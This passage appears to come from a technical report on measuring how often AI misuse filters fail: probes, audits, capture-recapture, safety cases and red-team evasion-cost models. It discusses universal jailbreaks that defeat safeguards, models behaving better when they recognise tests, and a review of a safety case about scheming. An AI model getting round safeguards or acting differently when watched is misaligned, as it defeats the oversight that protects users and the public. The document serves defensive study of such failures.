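A change in the number of blocked messages is also hard to interpret. Suppose the filter blocks 2,500 messages in a month, up from about 1,700. If attacks have increased by half and the filter hasn't changed, misses have probably increased by half too. If the operator has made the filter stricter, it may be missing fewer attacks, or only blocking more harmless messages. A steady count can be a worse sign than a rising one, because a new jailbreak that the filter never catches doesn't add to the count.

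Social media companies have the same problem. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user complained, but added that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The company prefers to measure prevalence, the share of all views that went to content breaking its rules, which it estimates from a sample of views. Prevalence includes views that occurred before the company removed the content, so content caught late still counts as a failure (Facebook, 2019).

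Prevalence would halve if half the attackers left, so, like the rates from replay, it is not a failure probability. To estimate that probability, the operator has to know how many demands were made on the control, which is easiest when the operator sends the demands itself.

### Probes sent through the live filter

A probe is a test demand that has a known correct outcome and is sent through the working control. The chat operator could write harmful requests that the filter should block, then send them at random times from ordinary-looking accounts. If the filter allows one, the operator's software records a miss and keeps the model's answer from leaving the system. The operator also needs harmless probes to measure false alarms.

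Suppose the operator sends 100 harmful probes a week and investigates if the filter misses four or more. If the filter misses each probe independently with probability $q$, the chance of an alarm in any week is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{100}{k}q^k(1-q)^{100-k}.$$

| Share of probes the filter blocks | Chance of an alarm in a week |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 99% |

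If 99% is normal for this filter, the operator gets about one false alarm a year. A fall to 95% has a 74% chance of triggering the alarm in the first week and a 93% chance within two. A fall to 98% doubles the number of misses but would go unnoticed for seven weeks on average.

Lowering the alarm threshold to three misses would catch the fall to 95% in 88% of weeks, but false alarms would rise to 8% of weeks. Sending more probes improves both figures. With 400 probes a week and a threshold of nine misses, false alarms stay at about 2% of weeks, and the alarm catches the fall to 95% in more than 99% of weeks.

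The right alarm level depends on the normal miss rate. If the filter normally misses one probe in 1,000, an alarm set at four misses would almost never sound, even if the miss rate rose tenfold. An alarm set at two would catch that rise in 26% of weeks and sound falsely about once in four years.

These figures assume independent probes. If the 100 probes are ten templates with ten rewordings each, and the filter treats all rewordings of a template alike, one weak template produces ten misses at once. False alarms then occur in about 10% of weeks instead of 2%, and the chance of detecting a fall to 95% drops from 74% to 40%.

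### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have long tested the people who inspect X-ray images of baggage. A system called threat image projection adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. Real bombs are so rare that an airport without such a system would have hardly any record of whether its screeners could spot one.

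Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report the method's main test in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed four years of results from a European airport, where 728 screeners responded to about 1.2 million artificial threats, shown in roughly 2.9% of bags. They compared these results with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

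Screeners who caught more of the artificial threats also caught more of the real items. A one-standard-deviation increase in a screener's score raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the artificial ones. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who catches 90% of the artificial threats to catch 90% of real ones.

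The chat operator's probes probably have the same strength and weakness. If the share of probes blocked falls from 99% to 95%, that is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a 99% score is much weaker evidence that the filter stops 99% of real attacks, which may be harder to block.

Probes can also show when a control is weak. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study that used projected threats to track screeners' performance during their shifts. When the workload was high, the share of threats they caught began to fall after ten minutes and then fell faster, which a list of confiscated items could not have shown.

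Buser and colleagues could not calculate how often screeners raised false alarms, because the system gave only total counts of the other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke ordinary rules, such as the limit on liquids. A count of a safety control's blocks likewise does not separate false alarms from correct blocks.

### Audits of allowed conversations

Probes cover only attacks that somebody thought of writing. To find others, the operator can have reviewers read conversations that the filter allowed.

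Reviewing a random sample of allowed conversations gives only a loose upper bound on the number of misses. If reviewers read 3,000 out of a million allowed conversations and find no misses, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1%, or about 1,000 misses in the million. They would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding a miss to lower the bound to 100. Meta often finds too few examples of rare violations to estimate their prevalence precisely, so it reports only an upper bound.

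Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on suspicious conversations. Suppose the million conversations contain 300 misses, and a second model's risk score places 250 of them among the 10,000 most suspicious. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 41% chance of containing no misses. If reviewers instead read 1,000 of the 10,000 most suspicious conversations and 2,000 of the rest, they should find about 25 misses.

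They can't treat those 25 as if they came from a random sample. Twenty-five out of 3,000 would imply more than 8,000 misses in the million. Each miss has to count for the number of conversations it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection. If $\pi_i$ is that chance for conversation $i$, the estimated total is

$$\hat{M}=\sum_{\text{misses found}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

Reviewers read one in ten of the suspicious conversations and found 25 misses, which gives an estimate of 250 in total. They read only one in 495 of the other conversations, so a single miss there would add 495 to the estimate.

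The weighted audit therefore measures misses in the suspicious group well but provides little information about the rest. Finding no misses in 2,000 conversations sampled from the other 990,000 is still compatible with about 1,500 misses in that group. If the second model overlooks the same attacks as the filter, those attacks will be in that group too, so the operator should keep sampling conversations that look harmless.

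*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day. Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score, which affects the item's chance of selection but not its final label. Every item that users saw has some chance of selection, and an item without a score gets a typical value. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not its results.

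Weighting can also help estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful answer to a particular request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. The researchers altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted the results to estimate the original rate. This method gave smaller errors than repeatedly sampling the unaltered model, especially when harmful answers were rarest. The method requires access to the model's internals and estimates the rate only for the requests tested.

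A language model labels Pinterest's samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. If it catches a share $r$ of real violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of innocent items, and it flags a share $m$ of the whole sample, the true share is

$$\frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

This correction works poorly when violations are very rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of the chat filter's misses and flags 0.10% of allowed conversations. If it wrongly flags 0.08% of harmless conversations, the filter missed about 220 violations per million allowed conversations. If it wrongly flags 0.05%, the filter missed about 560. Few operators could measure a false-alarm rate that precisely. If people check every flagged conversation, the false-alarm rate no longer matters, and the only uncounted misses are those the grader overlooked.

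### Estimating the misses that nobody found

If two reviewers examine the same conversations independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many misses both overlooked. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

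Suppose one reviewer finds 60 misses and the other finds 40, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 60, or a third. If the second reviewer finds a third of all misses, the 40 they found imply a total of 120. In general, if the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ misses and $n_{12}$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}=\frac{60\times40}{20}=120.$$

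The reviewers found 80 different misses between them out of an estimated total of 120, so about 40 remain unfound. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total has a margin of error of nearly 30.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to find the same misses. Suppose there are 280 misses, 40 obvious and 240 subtle. The first reviewer finds 30 of each kind, and the second finds 24 obvious ones and 16 subtle ones. If their findings are independent within each kind, they should have about 18 obvious misses and two subtle ones in common. The counts are still 60, 40 and 20, and the estimate is still 120, but the reviewers have overlooked 200 misses instead of 40.

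Misses that neither reviewer can recognise don't affect the estimate. If neither reads Welsh, there could be 1,000 misses in Welsh and the formula would still give 120. Two automated reviewers built on the same language model may share many such blind spots. Conversely, the estimate will be too high if one reviewer is good at spotting fraud and the other at spotting weapons, because they will have few findings in common.

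In tests on real software inspections, the method usually underestimated the number of defects. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. The chat operator has only two reviewers, so it could reasonably take 120 as a sign that many misses remain, but not as an upper limit.

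### Scanning old conversations with a newer detector

The operator can also run a newer detector over stored conversations and have people review any that it flags but the original filter allowed. Unlike replay, which gives old messages to a new system, this method re-examines the answers that users actually received. The newer detector could be the monitor that Piet and colleagues built for unfamiliar attacks. If it finds a jailbreak that the filter missed in March, the operator can correct the record for March and see how long the gap was open.

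Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) describe a similar audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in *Beyond Simulations*. When a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, Ash should give details of a crisis service. The underlying model can do this itself, and a separate classifier looks for conversations that need it. The researchers took 20,000 random conversations from September and December 2025 and had a language model judge each one four times. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

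The clinicians confirmed 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed a real risk. In 77 of them, the model had offered crisis resources anyway. The other three, all about self-harm, had received none, so the service as a whole had three misses. In one conversation, a user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, which a test author would be unlikely to invent, and the classifier did not flag later messages that used only the code.

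The classifier had also flagged 456 of the judge's conversations. If all of those were real cases, it missed 80 out of 536, or 15%. The true miss rate may be higher. Clinicians who read a separate random sample of 600 conversations without knowing the earlier verdicts found only six real cases. That suggests about 200 in the full 20,000 and a miss rate of around 40%, although six cases are too few for a precise figure.

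The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues apply the 3/n rule to the 600 conversations and report an upper bound of 0.5% on failures. But that is a share of all conversations, and only about 1% of them were demands, so a service that failed on half of the demands would still meet the bound. The upper bound on the failure probability is 39% when calculated from the six demands alone. Several of the study's authors, including its lead author, work for the company that makes Ash.

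A newer detector has its own blind spots. The judge flagged all six real cases in the random sample, but a detector that finds little more than half of real cases could also produce that result. The audit can find cases that both systems missed only by randomly reviewing conversations that neither flagged.

Running the new detector on a large archive also produces many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, reviewers will have to read about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations, which is still far less work than reading all of them.

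### When the monitoring itself stops

A week without recorded misses can mean that the filter worked or that the monitoring failed. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had this problem with threat image projection. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, the TSA switched off the system on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because the software was incompatible. At other airports, older machines couldn't send results automatically, and staff didn't send them by hand.

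In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results. Some had a good reason, such as having no flights for part of the year, but the TSA had no process for checking which airports had reported. It was using the incomplete results to decide which images to replace. GAO recommended that the TSA make airports submit complete results, and now lists that recommendation as implemented.

The chat operator can detect missing results by comparing the number of probes sent with the number of results recorded. If the operator sends 100 probes and the log contains 60 passes and no misses, the alarm for four misses doesn't go off, even though the filter may have missed the other 40. Missing results therefore need a separate alarm. The operator can also send a few probes through a test copy of the service with the filter off. If the log doesn't record those as misses, it wouldn't record real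 misses either.

Reviewers also need checking. If the operator hides 20 known misses among the conversations in an audit and the reviewers find 15, they are catching about 75% of misses of that kind. Pinterest similarly checks its automated labels by sending a random part of each day's sample to people and regularly retesting the labelling model on examples that experts have already judged.

### Privacy, tired reviewers and stale probes

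Reading allowed conversations means reading the private messages of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Meta's estimates of prevalence leave out private messages, but on a chat service nearly every conversation is private. Piet and colleagues wanted to test their detectors on real traffic and concluded that privacy restrictions made this impractical. An operator can reduce the intrusion by removing names, limiting who has access and letting people see only conversations that a program has flagged. However, people who see only flagged conversations can't find the misses that the program overlooks.

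Leaving users out also limits what an audit can show. If a fifth of users have opted out, finding no misses in a sample of the others puts no upper limit on the number of misses among that fifth.

Audits are tedious, and people are bad at finding rare things. If a million conversations contained 300 misses, a reviewer reading at random would see about one miss in every 3,300 conversations. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by having students search for a letter T among similar shapes. The T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials.

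This suggests that planted misses could keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance. But in a second experiment, the students searched for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the probes. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes help only when they closely resemble the real targets. If the same holds for reviewing conversations, reviewers who keep seeing planted weapons requests will get better at spotting those but little better at spotting fraud. Their success with the planted misses would then overstate how much they find overall.

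Probes also become less informative over time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a growing share of the artificial threats over four years, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. The screeners may have become more skilled or may have learned to recognise the images, but the data can't show which. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the number of images needed for a fairly reliable comparison between them rose from 93 to 189.

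Artificial threats can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a representative sample of images and found visible flaws or an unrealistic scenario in 34% of them. A model could recognise the chat operator's probes by their format, the accounts that send them or the time of day. It may then behave better than usual, as models sometimes do in other tests.

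Staff can recognise tests as well. The TSA ran covert tests in which local people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. When it hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners generally did worse than in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that screeners knew some of the local testers or had otherwise learned of the tests. If the chat operator's own engineers both maintain the filter and send the probes, someone outside the team should occasionally send a different set.

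A filter trained on every probe that gets through can improve on the probes without improving on real attacks, as can happen with a fixed test suite. If an operator deletes only difficult probes that the filter missed, calling them "unrealistic", the miss rate will also fall even though the filter hasn't changed. The TSA reviewed images that screeners often missed, in case they were unfairly difficult, but it also replaced images that were too easy.

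New tests should target the attacks that are most likely now. In 2019, GAO found that one of the two TSA offices running covert tests had chosen its scenarios largely by professional judgement rather than the agency's risk assessments. It concluded that the TSA had limited assurance that this office was testing for the most likely threats.

Comparing methods can show when the probes have stopped being useful. If the filter misses 1% of probes but reviewers keep finding successful attacks in a small sample of allowed conversations, the probes are probably too easy or the wrong kind. At the airport, the covert tests provided this comparison.

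### Probing the new type of attack

The chat operator's old log contained no tests of the new attack type that makes up 20% of current attacks, so the upper bound on the current failure probability remained about 20%.

Suppose an audit now turns up a few conversations in which the new attack succeeded. The operator uses them to write 200 varied probes, and the filter misses 30. The estimated failure probability for this type is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. If the 0.1% bound still holds for the other attacks, the overall figure is

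$$0.2\times15\%+0.8\times0.1\%\approx3\%.$$

That is much lower than the 20% the operator had to allow for, but it is thirty times the bound from the original 3,000 tests. At 20,000 harmful requests a year, the operator should expect about 600 misses, nearly all of them from the new type. An attacker who sends only that type would need about seven attempts on average, even if they learned nothing from each blocked request.

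The operator can now repair a specific weakness and measure the result. If the repaired filter blocks all 200 probes in a new set, the upper bound for the new type falls to 1.5%, and the overall bound falls to about 0.4%.

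## Using pass logs in a safety case

After its repair, the chat operator's filter had an upper bound of about 0.4% on its failure probability. Whether the service is safe enough to keep running also depends on what attackers could do with the answers they got. A safety case connects the failure probability to those consequences. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The argument breaks a top-level claim about the whole system into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly.

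The operator's top-level claim might be that the service adds no more than a tolerable amount to the risk of serious harm from misuse. It could rest on three sub-claims:

- The filter stops nearly all attacks of the kinds the operator knows about.
- Finding a new kind of attack takes longer than most attackers will spend.
- The operator will notice a new kind and fix the filter before much harm results.

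The clean scripted tests and probes are evidence for the first sub-claim only. Timed red teaming could support the second, and audits and records of past repairs could support the third. The 10,000 blocks in the live log are evidence of little more than the filter running. The top-level claim depends on all three sub-claims, so an assessor who is 90% confident in each could be as little as 70% confident that all three hold.

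### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues worked through a full example of a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a threshold $T$. The claim covers novice attackers, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get answers to them, in any order and with any wording. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's). The developer plots how many requests each person has fulfilled against the time they spent evading the safeguards. Red-teamers who would have lost their accounts keep them, but the developer adds the time a real user would need to get a new one. A separate red team measures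 that time. The developer then combines everyone's results into one smooth "evasion cost" curve.

The next step turns this curve into a risk. Let $p(t)$ be the chance that an attempt to cause large-scale harm succeeds after $t$ days, $f(t)$ the distribution of how long people are willing to try, $a$ the number of attempts a year and $D$ the average damage from a success. The yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

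The developer calculates this with the guarded assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the "uplift", the risk that the assistant adds. (The published formula for the case without an assistant contains the unguarded assistant's curve. This must be a misprint, because the uplift could then never be positive.)

Safeguards enter through $p(t)$. If a user makes $Q$ harmful requests a day, and getting $r$ of them past the safeguards takes $E(r)$ extra days, then

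$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The attacker makes the same progress as with an unguarded assistant, but later, and some give up before they get there.

In an invented example, 50% of attackers give up after 30 days, 40% after 60 and 10% after 120. With an unguarded assistant, these groups have a 5%, 10% and 20% chance, respectively, of succeeding before they give up. Without an assistant, the average chance is 1%.

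| Time spent evading safeguards | Average chance of success | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 7.5 points |
| Half a day for each day of progress | 5.7% | 4.7 points |
| 30 days to find a universal jailbreak, then none | 3.5% | 2.5 points |

The 30-day search helps most because half of the attackers give up before it ends. If someone then publishes the jailbreak, the first row applies to every attacker.

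This calculation doesn't use the number of blocked attempts. The operator's 3,000 scripted passes can't supply $E(r)$, because nobody spent time trying to work around the filter. A red-team log can, if it records how long each person worked and which of their requests were answered. If no requests were answered, the developer still has to decide how to extend the curve beyond the hours tested.

### What the red-team results must represent

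Four sub-claims connect the red-team exercise to the live service.

*The requests are representative.* The evidence for this is expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a representative set is hard to write when there are many routes to harm, and suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to innocent use. They reason that an attacker who can't get help with those tasks probably can't get help with the rest, but this inference needs its own evidence.

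*The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones.* In the example, the two differ only in how often they retrain on newly found jailbreaks. The live service retrains every 24 hours, while the test version retrains every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Experts judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. The chat operator would need a similar justification for every difference between the test copy and the live service, including any difference in the system prompt.

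*The red team is more capable than the attackers.* The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for success and gives them no shares in the company. These testers have at least the resources and information a novice would have. An assessor can use this as evidence about novices, but not about a well-funded criminal group.

*The model behaves in the test as it would in use.* Clymer and colleagues give two reasons to think that the assistant isn't just pretending to be safe. First, a model with goals of its own would be unlikely to want to help novices cause large-scale harm. This reason doesn't depend on the model's ability. Second, language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That assessment dates from 2025 and needs checking for each new model, given how often GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested.

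### The three policies and the one-month deadline

An evasion-cost curve measured before release describes the attacks that people could find at the time. The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies. It evaluates the safeguards before release and deploys the assistant only if the estimated risk is below $T$. It keeps evaluating them during deployment, with red-teamers who may search for months and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers might. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed $T$, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

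To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated attackers who begin at random times and a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless on a chosen day. The risk rises gradually because attackers still have to do the rest of the work, although they keep any progress they had already made. In the published run, the yearly rate of harm crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer who restricts access within one month stays below it.

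The authors call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three-month period comes from example values for the number of attempts, the damage, the chances of success and how long people keep trying. They describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when, but a widely shared jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise never have tried.

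The developer also needs time to notice the failure. If the month starts when an evaluation reveals the problem, the example leaves two months for detection. Probes based on old attacks might not reveal a new jailbreak in that time, so timely detection also depends on the continuing red-team search and on audits of allowed conversations.

### Harms that happen quickly

The argument works only if causing harm takes a long time. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it, and they note that a novice may need months. If a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm in a few days, perhaps with a cyber attack, the risk would rise almost at once to the level expected without safeguards. If that level were twenty times the threshold, a one-month response would expose the public to twenty months' worth of the tolerated risk.

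Harms that require only a few answers are also difficult to address. A 24-hour retraining cycle can limit an attacker who needs a hundred answers, but not one who needs only two and already has them. For both these harms and fast ones, the developer has to show that the safeguards are very unlikely to fail, which is much harder than showing that it can respond in time. The paper leaves fast harms as an open problem.

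### Evidence that expires

A safety case written on release day becomes misleading if its evidence goes out of date and nobody changes the claims. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register to prevent this. Each piece of evidence has an entry listing the claim it supports, the exact configuration tested, the date, a date for review and any final expiry date. The entry also lists the components that the evidence depends on and how critical each one is. When a component changes, the default response depends on both the dependency and the size of the change:

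| Dependency on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | review | retest | invalid |
| Relevant | no effect | review | retest |
| Peripheral | no effect | no effect | review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the operator can't use the evidence for new decisions until someone repeats the test. The evidence can still support the existing permission to operate until a stated deadline. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved. An entry that lists no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch.

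Srivastava illustrates the rules with an invented customer-service agent that must not complete refunds above a limit. The claim requires the 95% upper bound on the failure probability to be at most 10%. After 25 forced attempts with no failure, the bound is 13.7% and the claim stays unresolved. After 60 with no failure, the bound is 6.0% and the claim is supported. These bounds slightly exceed 3/n because they come from two-sided intervals. If the operator replaces the model, evidence that depends critically on it becomes invalid, and evidence that doesn't depend on it keeps its status. The defaults are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether such a register improves decisions.

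For the chat operator, the entries might look like this, with review dates that are only examples:

| Evidence | Sub-claim it supports | Retest when | Review at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 scripted passes | updates haven't weakened the filter on known attacks | the filter, threshold or grader changes | every release |
| 200 clean probes of the new attack type | the filter misses at most 1.5% of this type | the filter changes, or an audit finds a new variant | monthly |
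| Timed red teaming | a universal jailbreak takes long enough to find | the model or filter changes, or someone publishes a jailbreak | quarterly |
| Audit of allowed conversations | no common attack is going unnoticed | the service gains new users or features | monthly |

The operator needs review dates as well as triggers. A trigger works only for changes the operator hears about, and attackers don't announce new methods. A review date limits how long the operator can rely on old evidence without knowing it is out of date.

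One change can also affect several claims. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect" through requirements, arguments and evidence, which is hard to trace when the documents are poorly structured. If the operator adds a web browser to the service, the scripted tests and the threat experts' list of harmful requests both lose some of their value, because the model can now cause harm in ways the list doesn't cover.

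### Indicators that withdraw a claim

Operators can also decide in advance which observations would show that a claim is false. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires "safety performance indicators" for this purpose. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines one as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the operator has to revise the argument.

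The count of 10,000 blocks doesn't meet this definition, because no number of blocks could show that a claim about misses is false. The weekly probes meet it if the operator attaches them to a claim. For example, the operator could claim that the filter misses at most 1% of known attacks, and withdraw the claim whenever the filter misses four or more of 100 probes. The top-level claim then lacks one of its supports until the operator repairs the filter or finds other evidence.

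This limit still gives about one false alarm a year. Koopman and Kane discuss the same problem with cars. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident doesn't refute it, so engineers have to look at the whole fleet's record. The chat operator could treat a breach as a provisional withdrawal and send several hundred more probes the same day, since a yearly false alarm is much better than continuing to rely on a broken filter.

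*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) points out that a claim can be false even when every indicator is within its limit, because indicators detect only some of the ways it could be false. The paper proposes further indicators that monitor the first set. If an accident happens and no indicator has given a warning, the set is inadequate. The chat operator could apply the same test whenever an audit finds successful attacks in a week when every probe passed.

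According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires developers to use "leading" indicators, which change before anyone is hurt, as well as "lagging" ones such as accidents. For a misuse filter, a confirmed crime is a lagging indicator, while leading ones include missed probes, a jailbreak offered for sale, and a drop in the time red-teamers need to get past the filter. The standard also requires developers to link the data to the version that produced them and, when planning a software update, to consider whether the indicators need updating too.

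### Safety cases that change during use

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed connecting a safety case to monitoring, so that people revise the argument as the system operates. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes why a good record makes this necessary, using the example of an aircraft that steers itself along the runway centreline while taxiing. To get more aircraft through, the airport might let it stray a little further from the line before the automatic system disengages. If no accident follows, the looser limit seems safe, and someone loosens another limit. Safety engineers call this "practical drift", in which the risk rises while the record stays clean.

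A misuse filter can drift in the same way. Suppose users complain about false alarms, and the operator relaxes the threshold slightly five times in a year. If each change raises the miss rate by 30%, the filter will miss 3.7 times as many attacks at the end of the year as at the start. Each step looks like an improvement because blocks and complaints fall and the live log contains no misses. Srivastava's register could also let this happen, because it involves judging each change separately. Srivastava recommends a separate limit on accumulated small changes. The operator can also compare each new version with the one originally approved, not just the previous one.

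Some dynamic methods update the confidence in a claim automatically. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes using counts from operation to update Bayesian priors, then reassessing risk with the new probabilities. If a program did this with the chat service's live log and counted every message the filter allowed as a correct decision, each missed attack would wrongly raise confidence in the claim.

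Practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Safety-assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases have a more basic fault than old evidence. They think AI researchers have borrowed the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power without much of the practice that made it useful. In those industries, engineers begin the case with the design and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, remove or reduce them, and record why the remaining risk is acceptable. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and use tests to argue that it does nothing dangerous. The researchers contrast this with aircraft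 engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with tests such as firing birds into an engine forming only one part of the argument.

If this criticism is right, a pass log is weak support for a safety case however carefully the operator collects it, because it shows that a control worked but not why it should keep working. The customer-service agent's refund limit should keep working because a separate program on the server enforces it, whatever the model writes. A filter that recognises harmful text has no equivalent guarantee, but its operator could still record design decisions, such as having it read the whole conversation instead of one message at a time.

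Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They connect this with an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think that making a safety case well involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so the objection applies to how AI researchers have used the method.

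They mainly criticize *Safety cases for frontier AI* and an earlier framework that Clymer helped write. The criticism applies only partly to the misuse example, because its evaluations continue after release and its developer commits to acting on the results. But the example starts with a model that already has dangerous abilities, and several of its sub-claims are supported only by unspecified "expert assessment".

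*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a published safety case in detail. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. The main evidence was the model's failures on DeepMind's tests. The reviewers judged that these results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on similar tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

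Some of the gaps that Barrett and colleagues found would also affect a case built on pass logs. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails, or who would use it and for what. The reviewers also wanted the case to state and justify how long it would remain valid, and to specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it. They thought this especially important because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case said were missing. The review was limited because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.

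Their review took six people about three months, each working roughly one day a week. OpenAI put four successive models into ChatGPT in about seven months, so a review at that pace could easily end after OpenAI had replaced the model under review. To keep up, outside reviewers would need to start before release or reuse the parts of an earlier review that still apply.

### Whether a rough model is better than none

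Clymer and colleagues respond to the objection that their numbers are too uncertain by arguing that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model, provided people treat its results with caution. Someone has to decide whether to release the assistant, and even without a model they will make assumptions about how many attackers there are and how long they will persist. Writing those assumptions down lets other people dispute them.

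The reply is stronger for some of the model's outputs than for others. In the invented example above, a 30-day search for a jailbreak removed two thirds of the risk that the assistant added. The number of attempts and the damage from each cancel out of that fraction, but it still depends on how long attackers are willing to try, which is also hard to know.

The time available to respond is much more fragile. Suppose the risk is at 40% of the threshold when the safeguards fail, then rises steadily over six months to 160%. It crosses the threshold after three months, as in the published simulation. Changing only the estimated number of attempts gives very different results:

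| Number of attempts | Risk before the failure | Risk six months later | Crosses the threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 20% of threshold | 80% | never |
| As estimated | 40% | 160% | three months |
| Twice the estimate | 80% | 320% | about two weeks |

In every row, the service is below the threshold beforehand, so the developer would have no warning that the estimate was wrong. In the last row, a one-month response is too slow. For rare and serious crimes, a twofold error in the number of attempts would not be surprising.

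The calculation is still useful because it shows how heavily the one-month deadline depends on this estimate. It becomes harmful if the developer reports "three months" as a finding and plans around it. Barrett and colleagues had a similar experience when two of them tried a formal method for weighing DeepMind's evidence. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but the outputs were not directly useful, and they gave their verdicts in words instead of numbers. A developer who can't narrow the range of plausible estimates should plan to restrict access within two weeks and can take longer over the permanent repair.
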